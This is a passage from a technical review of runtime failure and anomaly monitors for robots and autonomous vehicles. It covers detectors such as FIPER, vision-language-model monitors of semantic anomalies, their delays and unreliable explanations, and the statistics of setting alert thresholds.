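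For uncertainty, FIPER has the policy generate many alternative plans for the same scene. It divides space into small bins, counts how many plans put the robot's hand in each bin at each future moment, and calculates the entropy:

entropy = −Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* ln *q<sub>i</sub>*

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of plans in bin *i*. Entropy is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups and high when they are scattered.

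Measuring only how far apart the plans are would be misleading. Suppose a robot can go around a cup on either side. Five of its ten plans pass 10 cm to the left, and five pass 10 cm to the right. Another robot's ten plans are spread evenly from 9 cm left to 9 cm right, so some would hit the cup. With bins 2 cm wide, the results are as follows.

| Plans | Variance (cm²) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five left, five right | 100 | 0.69 |
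| Ten scattered | 33 | 2.30 |

Variance rates the first robot as more uncertain, although it has two good options. Entropy correctly rates the second as more uncertain.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short recent period and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. The researchers set the thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses scores from past successful runs to limit false alarms. They needed 50 such runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

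The monitor's performance depends on scoring a recent period of each run. When it used only the current moment, it flagged most successful runs. When it added up scores from the start of each run, as an earlier method does, it detected failures late. Failed runs usually last longer, so their totals grew mainly because of their length.

The tests of FIPER used three simulated tasks, including stacking blocks, and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Some runs had unfamiliar conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The table shows averages over the five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Detection time is the time of the alarm as a fraction of the maximum run length.

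| Monitor | What it uses | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | Scenes | 0.61 | 9% |
| logpZO | Scenes | 0.69 | 35% |
| RND-A | Actions | 0.62 | 34% |
| STAC | Actions | 0.68 | 42% |
| FIPER, unfamiliarity only | Scenes | 0.67 | 18% |
| FIPER, entropy only | Actions | 0.74 | 25% |
| FIPER | Both | 0.78 | 30% |

PCA-kmeans detected failures early only because it also flagged about three-quarters of the successful runs. FIPER was the most accurate on average, although other monitors slightly beat it at sorting and stacking blocks. It did best on the two real tasks, with balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.96. For every method, the researchers chose the settings that performed best across these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

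FIPER flagged 91% of failed runs, but also 35% of successful ones. At those rates, a robot that fails in one run in ten would trigger about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones in every 100 runs. A stricter type of threshold reduced false alarms to 16% of successful runs, but FIPER then caught only 72% of failures, and the average alarm came 47% of the way through the run. With the original thresholds, raising an alarm when either score was high caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs.

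### Failure detectors for vision-language-action models

FIPER's tests used policies that each perform a single task. Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produce movements for many tasks. In 2026, researchers published several failure detectors for these models. The table lists five, but researchers evaluated them with different measures and tests, so the figures do not show which is best.

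| Detector | What it reads | Needs failed runs? | Results in new conditions | When it warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | The model's internal signals | Yes | Balanced accuracy 0.71–0.89 on unseen simulated tasks, 0.91–0.97 on a real robot | Near the start of the failure |
| FailureSpot | The model's internal signals | Yes, some marked with the moment of failure | AUROC 0.78–0.83 on unseen tasks for two models, 0.50–0.56 for a third | Before the average start of failure, at its best setting |
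| SAFECAST | The model's internal signals | Yes | F1 of 0.54 and 0.81 for two models on a real robot | No times in its main results |
| PFD | Plans from slightly altered copies of the model | Only to tune one setting | Average AUROC 0.87 on altered tasks | On average 56% of the way through |
| VLA-FAIL | Internal signals and changes between successive plans | No | Area under the precision–recall curve 0.94 and 0.72 for two models on altered tasks | Time score of 0.18 and 0.47, where 0 is immediate and 1 is a miss |

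Detectors trained on failed runs can learn to associate normal movements with failure, because researchers usually label the whole run as a failure. A robot may pick up a carrot correctly and drop it only at the end, but the detector may learn to treat every moment of that run as bad. SAFE, a 2025 detector that several of these projects use for comparison, has this weakness.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train on pairs of runs, one failed and one successful. The highest score in the failed run must exceed the highest in the successful one, but can occur at any time. The training also finds the sharpest rise in the score during the failed run and encourages higher scores after it than before. Compared with labelling every moment of a failed run as a failure, this raised balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points on both models tested.

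Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, instead had people mark the moment when each failure began. To save work, they did this only for the 15% of runs from the training tasks on which their detector was most uncertain. On seven unseen tasks, the detector worked fairly well for two models, π0 and π0-FAST, but was close to chance at separating failed runs from successful ones for a third, OpenVLA. The researchers suggest this is because OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, which leaves no overlapping plans to compare and makes one of the signs of failure used in training less informative.

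Collecting failures in altered conditions can also help. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) ran robots with extra objects in view and reworded instructions, then added these runs to the training and calibration data for SAFE. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On a real robot running π0, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But most of the π0 runs failed, so labelling every run a failure would have scored 0.73. This comparison somewhat understates SAFECAST's performance, because its score is an average over nine thresholds, some of them probably poor choices. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 from labelling every run a failure.

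PFD needs no failures to train on. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make four copies of the model and add small random changes to their weights. The copies should produce similar plans if training has firmly established what to do in a scene. Otherwise, their plans may differ widely, and the detector raises an alarm. The robot follows only the original model. The researchers did use failed runs to choose the strength of the changes. The best strength was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on a real robot, where 0.3 made the detector worse than chance.

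*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) learns what is normal without using failed runs. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between the model's internal signals and those from its training data. It also compares each new plan with the unused part of the previous one, since a robot that keeps changing its plan for the same movement may be failing. It raises an alarm when either measure is high, whereas FIPER requires both. VLA-FAIL can therefore catch failures that affect only one measure, but a poor measure can cause false alarms. On a real kitchen task with the model π0.5, comparing plans scored 0.99 on its own, but the combination scored only 0.74.

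The warning times in FIPER and PFD show how far into a run the alarm came, but not whether it came before the failure. If a robot drops a cup 20% of the way through a run and triggers an alarm at 30%, the alarm still appears early. Ma and colleagues give better evidence because people marked when the failures began. At the setting with the highest accuracy, their alarms came before the average start of failure, but an average can hide late alarms in some runs. Some early alarms may also be false alarms in runs that later failed for another reason.

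### Why novelty is a poor stand-in for failure

Detecting unfamiliar scenes has the advantage of needing no examples of failure, but a policy may succeed in an unfamiliar scene and fail in a familiar one. In Lee and Har's simulations, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of runs in one set of tasks after the researchers changed the objects' appearance. In another set, it failed in 4.6% of runs under the original conditions.

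Suppose a robot with similar success rates does 1,000 runs, 200 of them with altered objects. It fails in about 12 of the altered runs and about 40 of the 800 familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 200 altered runs and nothing else. Only 6% of its alarms would be for real failures, and it would miss 40 of the 52 failures, or 77%.

Novelty detectors have given uneven results in tests. Lee and Har tested random network distillation, the method FIPER uses for unfamiliar scenes, on 12 sets of altered tasks. When they changed the objects' appearance, its AUROC was 0.968 in one set of tasks and 0.542 in another. A simpler method ranged from 0.948 to 0.362, and at the lowest score successful runs usually looked more unusual than failed ones. These tests were difficult for novelty detectors because every run was altered, so the detectors had to separate success from failure by the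 degree of novelty, and detecting a change was not enough.

Examples of past failures do not fully solve the problem. Park and colleagues gave five distance and novelty detectors both successful and failed runs. On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, the Mahalanobis detector's balanced accuracy fell from 67.0% to 51.3%, close to chance. Others declined less, including a novelty detector that scored 0.895 on familiar kitchen tasks with a real robot and 0.837 on unseen ones.

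Novelty detection can work well when a robot's task is narrow. Lee and Har trained a real robot to put a green cup in a box and then gave it a black cup. Random network distillation, a novelty detection method, separated the 20 failures from the 30 successes with an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.862 for their own detector. They suggest that novelty and failure are more closely linked when a robot performs a single task in a fixed setting.

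A robot may also fail while moving in a familiar way. In one simulation, Lee and Har moved a plate, and the robot picked up a bowl and put it down where the plate had been. This is a contextual anomaly because the same movement would have been correct if the plate had not moved. Their detector caught the failure because the altered copies of the model output different actions.

Failures can even look steadier than successes. Ma and colleagues found that π0 often fails by repeating the same grasp, with nearly identical plans each time. They trained a detector using only signs such as inconsistent plans and unusually large or small movements. Its AUROC for separating π0's failed and successful runs was about 0.36, well below chance. The repeated grasps are a likely reason, since the detector treated consistent plans as a sign of success.

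Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops early or ignores its instruction, because both its internal signals and its plans may look normal. They suggest adding a model that interprets images and language, which could check whether the robot is following its instruction.

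## Using language models to judge unusual scenes

In some anomalies, every object is familiar and only the combination is misleading. Tesla's driving software has disengaged because of unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck, and has braked for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such cases semantic anomalies. A truck carrying traffic lights is unusual, but the car's object detector may correctly identify the lights, and a novelty detector may not flag the scene because traffic lights and trucks are both common in the training data.

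People usually understand these scenes at once. Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text about everyday life, so researchers have tested whether the models can do the same.

### From camera image to verdict

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that checks two images a second. An object detector that accepts descriptions in ordinary words turns each image into a short list, such as "a traffic light on a truck" and "a car on the road". Software then inserts the list into a prompt that gives the language model the role of fault monitor for an autonomous vehicle.

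The prompt asks four questions about each object:

1. Is it common to see this while driving?
2. Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
3. Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
4. Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model writes out its answers, labels each object normal or anomalous, and then labels the whole scene. The prompt includes worked examples, one of which describes a pedestrian with a bright green balloon that a car might mistake for a green light. The monitor has no access to the car's internal signals or planned movements, so it can judge whether a car could misread something in the scene but not whether this car has done so.

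### Results in a driving simulation

The researchers tested the monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator. Some drives included a stop sign on a billboard, a truck carrying a traffic light, or a strange object beside the car's lane, such as an elephant or a boat. Others had only ordinary stop signs and traffic lights. They compared the monitor with two conventional detectors. One, SCOD, estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is, and the other uses the Mahalanobis distance from normal images.

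| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms | Object-detector errors caught | False alarms in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% | 9% | 42% |
| Language model with perfect scene descriptions | 100% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% | 80% | 46% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% | 39% | 55% |

The language model caught 92% of the 50 semantic anomalies, but the scoring was generous. The researchers counted a hit if the model raised a flag at any time while an anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms image by image. A monitor that flagged 22% of images at random would catch about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten images, or five seconds. The Mahalanobis detector had nearly the same false-alarm rate as the language model but caught only 48% of the anomalies, so the language model probably did much better than chance.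 Still, the 92% overstates how reliably it recognised an anomaly in a given image.

Many of the mistakes came from errors in the scene description. For instance, the object detector described a real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard, and the language model had no way to correct it. When the researchers supplied perfect descriptions, the monitor caught every anomaly and the false alarm rate fell to 8%. At two images a second, that rate would still produce a false alarm about every six seconds if each flag triggered an alert.

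The last two columns of the table show the reverse result. They cover drives without semantic anomalies, where the task was to notice errors by the car's own object detector. SCOD caught 80% of the errors and the language model 9%, even though the language model flagged 42% of the images without errors. The language model's scene description came from a separate object detector, so it never received the faulty output. SCOD's 80% also depended on thresholds that the researchers had loosened for the conventional detectors in this test, allowing false alarms on about half of the correct images. Because the methods find different faults, a car that needs protection from both semantic anomalies and object detector errors needs both kinds of monitor.

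A second experiment used a robot arm that puts coloured blocks into bowls. The researchers added an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of these scenes, and an autoencoder flagged 51%. But the language model was poor at predicting failure, flagging 83% of the runs that failed and 90% of those that succeeded. The arm failed in about 30% of runs even without an added object, often for no visible reason, and a monitor that detects only confusing objects cannot predict such failures.

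### What newer models changed

Elhafsi and colleagues used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which is now obsolete. Later models can interpret images directly, so they don't need the error-prone scene description. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V images of the same simulated driving scenarios. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it caught 89% of the anomalies with 10% false alarms. The scoring may have differed from that of the first experiment, since SCOD's hit rate also rose, from 30% to 40%.

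Tests on real images have given more mixed results. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (Loukas, Bassir and colleagues, 2025) uses 12 scenes that had caused trouble for automated driving systems, including a truck carrying traffic lights. Four open language models labelled all 12 as anomalies, but the test included no normal scenes, so a model that always answered "anomaly" would have done equally well. The object detector's vocabulary also included phrases written for these scenes, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", so the detector did much of the work of identifying the unusual objects before the language models began. The language models' stated confidence ranged from 18% to 85% for the truck scene and from 5% to 95% across all the scenes.

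Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, showed 32 vision-language models real driving images, some normal and some anomalous, and asked only whether each scene was anomalous. GPT-5 detected 77% of the anomalies, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70% and Claude Opus 4.1 38%. All three are now old models.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's hit rate rose from 62% to 90% when it was told to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before judging the scene. However, this took five queries per image instead of one.

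Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on thousands of labelled images raised its hit rate from 48% to 91% and brought its overall accuracy to 94%. Part of that gain may come from learning this dataset's labelling style. Gemini wrote the first version of the labels, two people reviewed and corrected them, and the training and test images came from the same collection.

Video is harder to judge. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B on clips made for the hazard perception part of the British driving test. It caught 77% of the hazards, but only 38% of its alarms were correct. When they compressed the model's weights to the 4-bit NF4 format, it caught only 10.6% of the hazards. The same compression had not reduced its performance on still photographs of damaged roads, so a test on photographs would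 not have revealed the problem. They conclude that the monitor must not be a car's only safety layer.

### Judging what the car did

All these monitors judge only the scene, but a contextual anomaly also depends on the car's behaviour, since a stop sign on a billboard matters only if the car reacts to it. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore split the judgement into two stages in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*.

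First, a vision-language model processes a short video clip that ends before the car's decisive action and predicts whether a good driver would continue, slow down, stop or wait. The monitor then compares this prediction with the car's actual movement. In one example, the model identified a stop sign as part of a billboard and predicted that the car should continue. The car instead braked from about 45 mph to a standstill, so the monitor flagged it.

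On 235 clips, the monitor caught 77% of the inappropriate actions and passed 88% of the appropriate ones. The same model judging the video in a single step caught 54% and passed 93%. Performance on real roads could be considerably worse, because another AI model generated all the clips and the researchers chose part of the prompt by testing more than 30 wordings on these same clips.

The monitor was also much better at catching needless reactions than ignored hazards, which are often more dangerous. In a version of the test where people marked the moment of decision, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a billboard, but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, such as a fire hose across the road. The monitor cannot flag a car that should have slowed but kept its speed, because the comparison rule treats "continue" and "slow down" as equivalent.

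### The speed problem

A language model generates text one piece at a time, so a model that writes out its reasoning may answer too late. The table shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h in the time each monitor needs. The monitors ran on different computers, so small differences between them mean little.

| Monitor | Typical time per judgement | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained model (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 0.08 s | 1 m |
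| Cosmos-Reason1-7B (Runwal and colleagues) | 0.5 s | 7 m |
| GPT-3.5 with written reasoning (Sinha and colleagues) | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning (Sinha and colleagues) | 18.9 s | 262 m |
| GPT-5 (Brusnicki and colleagues) | 28.7 s | 399 m |
| Two-stage video monitor (Adejumo and colleagues) | 46.9 s | 651 m |

The fastest two save time largely by leaving out the explanation. The small trained model outputs only two tokens (short pieces of text), and Runwal and colleagues limited their model's output to three. Better software also helped, as Cosmos-Reason1-7B originally took about 25 seconds per image on the same hardware.

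### A fast check and a slow one

Sinha and colleagues combine a fast monitor with a slow one in a system called AESOP. The fast monitor uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Before deployment, the researchers compute embeddings for descriptions of scenes the robot has handled well. During operation, the monitor compares the current scene with all of them:

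score = −max<sub>*i*</sub> cos(*e*<sub>now</sub>, *e<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *e*<sub>now</sub> is the embedding of the current scene, *e<sub>i</sub>* is that of a past scene, and the cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings are similar. The score is high if no past scene resembles the current one. The threshold is set so that 95% of the past normal scenes score below it. Suppose the threshold is −0.80 and the most similar past scene has a cosine of 0.70. The score is then −0.70, which is above the threshold, so the monitor flags the current scene.

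On a small computer suitable for a drone, detecting the objects and computing an embedding took about 0.05 seconds. If the fast check flags an anomaly, it starts the slow monitor, a language model that classifies the anomaly as dangerous or harmless and selects a fallback. In one flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check, but the language model classified it as harmless and the drone landed as planned. In another, a second drone was already on the landing spot, so the first drone diverted to a different spot.

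The drone must still have a safe option when the answer arrives. AESOP's planner therefore keeps calculating several routes, one to the goal and one to each fallback site. It requires the fallback routes to be identical for the first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest the language model should take to answer. After a flag, the drone follows this shared section, usually descending and slowing down, so it can still reach whichever fallback the model chooses. Sinha and colleagues prove that this holds if the drone moves as predicted and the answer arrives within *K* steps.

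In 500 simulated scenarios, a drone whose planner allowed for the language model's delay reached the site the model chose every time. A planner that kept fallback routes but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning a fallback only after the danger appeared succeeded in 15%. These figures show the benefit of allowing for the delay, but not whether the model chose well. In a separate text-based test with an air taxi, GPT-4 intervened in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

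The simulation also assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. In the researchers' timing tests, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. A longer wait requires a longer shared section. A drone can often provide this by hovering, but a car on a motorway may not be able to.

The fast monitor misses some anomalies, which then never reach the slow one, and it also raises false alarms. In the simulated driving scenes, embeddings from the language model Mistral caught 95% of anomalies with a 5% false alarm rate, but the researchers had supplied correct lists of objects. Embeddings computed directly from images caught 86% at the same false alarm rate. When the stored examples came only from other routes, the false alarm rate rose to 57% because the monitor flagged unfamiliar scenery.

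FORTRESS, a successor presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), does the slow work before any alarm. While the robot is operating normally, a vision-language model looks for possible fallback sites, such as empty flat roofs. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". If a monitor then raises an alarm, the robot uses fast embeddings to find places that resemble those dangers and plans a route around them.

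The best embedding model identified dangerous places with a balanced accuracy of 0.90, using descriptions of a building site recorded by a walking robot. The slower reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.87 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. Two other embedding models scored only 0.73 and 0.66, so the method's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of embedding model.

### Delays on a working robot

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) reports the delay from taking a picture to delivering an explanation or alert. The small wheeled robot sent its images to external computers for processing. In 125 trials, the delay ranged from 2.5 to 25.2 seconds and averaged 6.0 seconds. An earlier version averaged 20 seconds and typically produced its result after the robot had acted.

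The verdict was correct in 114 of the 125 trials, or 91%. In another test with 196 images, accuracy was 82%, with 15 misses and 20 false alarms. The hazards on the robot's route were large printed pictures that filled most of its view, which made them easy to notice. The pictures also make the result hard to interpret, because a monitor that mistakes a picture of a hazard for a real one is counted as correct in this test, but the same mistake on a road would make a car brake for a billboard.

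### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A language model can give an operator a reason for an alert, which an anomaly score cannot, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict. Elhafsi and colleagues found two wrong verdicts that flipped when they listed the same objects in a different order. In one, the model had raised an alarm because a building by the road could block the car's view. In the other, it had judged a stop sign on a billboard to be normal because an autonomous vehicle "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Neither explanation mentioned the order of the list. They also noticed that explanations often closely followed the examples in the prompt.

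One way to test a stated reason is to remove the object it names and run the monitor again. If the alarm remains, the object was not necessary for it. Part of the reason is easier to trust in Adejumo and colleagues' two-stage monitor, because the model reaches its verdict by applying a fixed rule to the predicted action and the actual movement. It applied the rule correctly in 180 of the 181 clips where the prediction was acceptable. An operator can therefore rely on "the car stopped when the monitor predicted it should continue" as the cause of the alert, but the model's explanation of why the car should continue is still unverified.

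An alert that gives a plausible but wrong reason could mislead an operator. Suppose a car is about to stop for traffic lights carried on a truck, and the alert identifies a building beside the road as the problem. The operator may check the building, find nothing wrong and dismiss the alert even though there is a real problem, or may believe the explanation, deal with the building and overlook the truck.

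Some evidence supports the first effect among passengers. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated driverless car with accurate or inaccurate explanations. The car drove identically in each version, but wrong explanations lowered people's confidence in its driving. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which also reports these results, gives average confidence ratings of 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 when the car described its action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and 2.84 when both the description and the reason were wrong.

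Those viewers could compare each explanation with the road. Kaufman and colleagues also cite earlier research on other AI systems in which non-experts tended to overlook wrong explanations and believe the system. A remote operator who has only a few camera images may be closer to the position of those non-experts. In the survey by Sotomi and colleagues, 77% of 30 participants found the robot's information clear and useful, but this does not show that the information was correct.

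## Deciding when a score becomes an alert

A monitor produces a score at every check. The simplest way to decide which scores become alerts is to set a threshold and alert the operator whenever a score exceeds it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more anomalies.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

Suppose a monitor scores each ten-second window of a robot's operation, and one window in 1,000 is anomalous. In this invented example, the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for normal windows and 3.05 for anomalous ones. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms.

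| Threshold | Anomalous windows flagged | Normal windows flagged | Cost per 1,000 windows (in false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98% | 15.9% | 161 |
| 1.64 | 92% | 5% | 58 |
| 2.28 | 78% | 1.1% | 33 |
| 3.09 | 48% | 0.1% | 53 |

The cheapest threshold follows from comparing the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a window is anomalous, given its score. An alert is wasted if the window is normal, so sending one costs (1 − *p*)*C<sub>F</sub>* on average, where *C<sub>F</sub>* is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs *pC<sub>M</sub>*, where *C<sub>M</sub>* is the cost of a miss. An alert is therefore the cheaper choice when

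*p* > *C<sub>F</sub>* / (*C<sub>F</sub>* + *C<sub>M</sub>*)

This is the standard rule when one kind of error is worse than the other, as in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should send an alert whenever the probability of an anomaly is above about 1%.

Bayes' rule turns this into a condition on the score *s*. Let *π* be the base rate, the share of windows that are anomalous, and let *f*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) and *f*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) measure how common the score is in anomalous and normal windows. The monitor should send an alert when

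*f*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) / *f*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) > (1 − *π*)*C<sub>F</sub>* / *πC<sub>M</sub>*

Here the right-hand side is 9.99. For two bell curves with averages 0 and *d* and a standard deviation of 1, the threshold is *d*/2 + ln(9.99)/*d*. With *d* = 3.05 this gives 2.28, which is the threshold in the table row with the lowest loss.

The base rate and the costs affect the best decision only through this ratio (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010). An anomaly that is ten times rarer needs the same threshold if missing it costs ten times as much. If the cost of a miss rises to that of 1,000 false alarms and the base rate stays the same, the best threshold falls to about 1.5, and the monitor flags 6% of normal windows.

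In practice, estimates of the harm from each kind of error are guesses. The harm from a false alarm is especially easy to underestimate, because it includes any effect on how operators treat later alerts as well as the time spent checking.

### The base-rate problem

When anomalies are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than hits. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that correspond to a real anomaly, is

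PPV = *hπ* / (*hπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

where *h* is the hit rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With the threshold at 1.64, the monitor in the example has 92% hits and 5% false alarms. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 are anomalous and the monitor catches 92 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal windows. Only 92 of its 5,087 alerts are real, or about 1.8%, and the operator receives about 18 false alarms an hour.

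Catching all 100 anomalies would raise the PPV only to 2.0%, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while keeping the hit rate at 92% would raise it to about 48%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits such software's performance.

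A stricter threshold alone, however, cannot raise the PPV to 48% without losing hits. In the example, a threshold of 3.09 cuts false alarms to 0.1%, but the hit rate falls to 48% and the PPV reaches only 33%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) makes the same point about systems that flag people, where a very strict threshold brings the PPV close to 1 only by flagging almost nobody. Reaching a PPV of 48% without losing those hits requires a monitor that better separates normal from anomalous windows.

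A threshold with a low PPV can still be the right choice. At 2.28, the threshold that minimizes expected loss, only about 6% of alerts are real. That is reasonable if checking an alert takes a few seconds and missing a real anomaly means a crash, provided that operators keep checking.

### What to count

A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without its unit. Elhafsi and colleagues' language-model monitor has a false-alarm rate of 22% per image, which at two images a second means about 1,600 wrongly flagged images in an hour of uneventful driving. These would form about 1,240 separate bursts if each flag were independent of the last, or fewer, longer bursts if the flags clustered. The per-image rate doesn't show whether they cluster.

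Elhafsi and colleagues also counted hits per event but false alarms per image, which makes random flagging look better than it is. *Targeted Event Detection* (2010) shows how to calculate this effect. If a monkey ignores the data and flags a share *α* of checks at random, and an event allows *W* checks, its hit rate is

1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*W*</sup>

With 5% false alarms and 20 checks, or ten seconds at two checks a second, the monkey catches 64% of events.

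Counting alarms over time is closer to what an operator experiences. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a paper on detecting events with radio signals, measures false alarms per minute of event-free time. It also counts an event as detected only if the first alarm arrives before a deadline.

Designers can also set the threshold according to how many alerts operators can handle. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) describes a test with about 4,650 events a minute and a budget of one alert a minute. The monitor could therefore flag only events so unusual that normal data would produce them less than 0.0215% of the time. This fixed threshold produced 0.64 alerts a minute. Recalculating it every minute as the flow of events changed produced fewer alerts and spread them more evenly.

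If a monitor checks twice a second, a budget of one false alarm an hour lets it flag at most 0.014% of normal checks. The danger of such a budget is that the alert threshold becomes stricter when the monitor has more to check, even if those periods are the most dangerous.

### Persistence, grouping and hysteresis

Many false alarms are brief, so designers often add a persistence rule, which sends an alert only after several flags in a row. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 22% of images at random, at two images a second. Requiring three consecutive flags would cut false alarms from about 1,240 an hour to about 60.

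Real errors are rarely so random. Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor wrongly flagged 46% of images on ordinary drives with traffic lights, but only 9% on those with stop signs. If a monitor wrongly flags a traffic light for as long as the light is in view, waiting for a third flag will not prevent a false alert.

Requiring three flags in a row also delays real alerts by at least two checks, or one second at this rate. If the monitor has an independent 80% chance of recognising an anomaly in each image, it needs 4.8 checks on average to get three flags in a row, compared with 1.25 to get one. The alert comes about 1.8 seconds later on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 24 metres in that time. A looser rule, such as three flags in the last five checks, can still trigger an alert if the monitor misses an occasional image.

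The review *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that a 14-second alarm delay halved false alarms in an intensive care unit and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%. In trauma care, where 6,701 patients set off 316,688 alarms in a year, a two-second delay would have removed 25% of the alarms and a five-second delay 49%. Delays of several seconds may be acceptable in a hospital but too long to be useful on the road.

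A monitor can accumulate evidence instead of counting flags. In one such method, CUSUM, a running total rises with each suspicious reading and falls with each normal one, but never below zero. The monitor sends an alert when the total passes a threshold, so one very strong reading can have the same effect as several weak ones.

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) detects unknown ships by accumulating evidence over the bursts of radio signals that ships transmit to identify themselves. With a low threshold, unknown ships triggered an alarm after a median of 5.8 bursts, but 13.8% of trials with genuine ships produced false alarms. A high threshold cut false alarms to 1.0% but missed 37% of unknown ships within the 50 bursts allowed. The number of bursts needed to trigger an alarm was roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per burst. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, accumulating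 evidence caught 85.3% of unknown ships, compared with 65.9% for alerting on the first sufficiently suspicious burst.

How long a monitor should wait before raising an alert depends on the task. Römer and colleagues tested a robot monitor that adds up scores over a recent period, and found that longer periods generally made it more accurate but delayed its alarms. They suggest that a surgical robot may need early warnings even if more of them are false. Waiting longer may suit a warehouse, where a misplaced object is often harmless but a person has to check every false alarm.

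A monitor can group alarms that come close together into a single alert, which reduces the number of alerts without delaying the first one. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) tested this for a phone system that listens for signs of distress and asks the user's friends to check each alarm before it goes to the police. One volunteer's phone produced 304 false alarms in 57 hours. Suppressing repeats for 30 minutes left 20, and suppressing them for an hour left 18. Another volunteer's phone produced 1,197 false alarms in 13.5 hours, which the 30-minute rule reduced to 14.

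Grouping alerts can hide a second, real problem. If each of the first volunteer's 20 alerts started a 30-minute silence, the phone would be silent for 10 of the 57 hours. For a fleet, designers can reduce this risk by grouping alerts only when they concern the same vehicle and the same type of anomaly.

Hysteresis prevents an alert from flickering on and off when the score stays close to the threshold. It uses one threshold to start an alert and a lower one to end it, for example 6 and 4. If the scores are 6.2, 5.8, 6.1, 5.7, 6.3 and 3.9, a single threshold of 6 produces three alerts, and hysteresis produces one. The alert starts just as early but ends later, so the operator may still see it after the problem has gone.

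### Conformal calibration

The cost calculation requires designers to know how scores are distributed, which they rarely do. Conformal calibration instead sets a threshold from past normal runs, without assuming any particular distribution. In this invented example, the designers have nine normal runs and want at most 20% of future normal runs to cause a false alarm.

1. Use normal runs that played no part in training the monitor.
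2. Find the highest score in each run and sort the results: 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.1, 3.5, 3.9, 4.4, 5.2.
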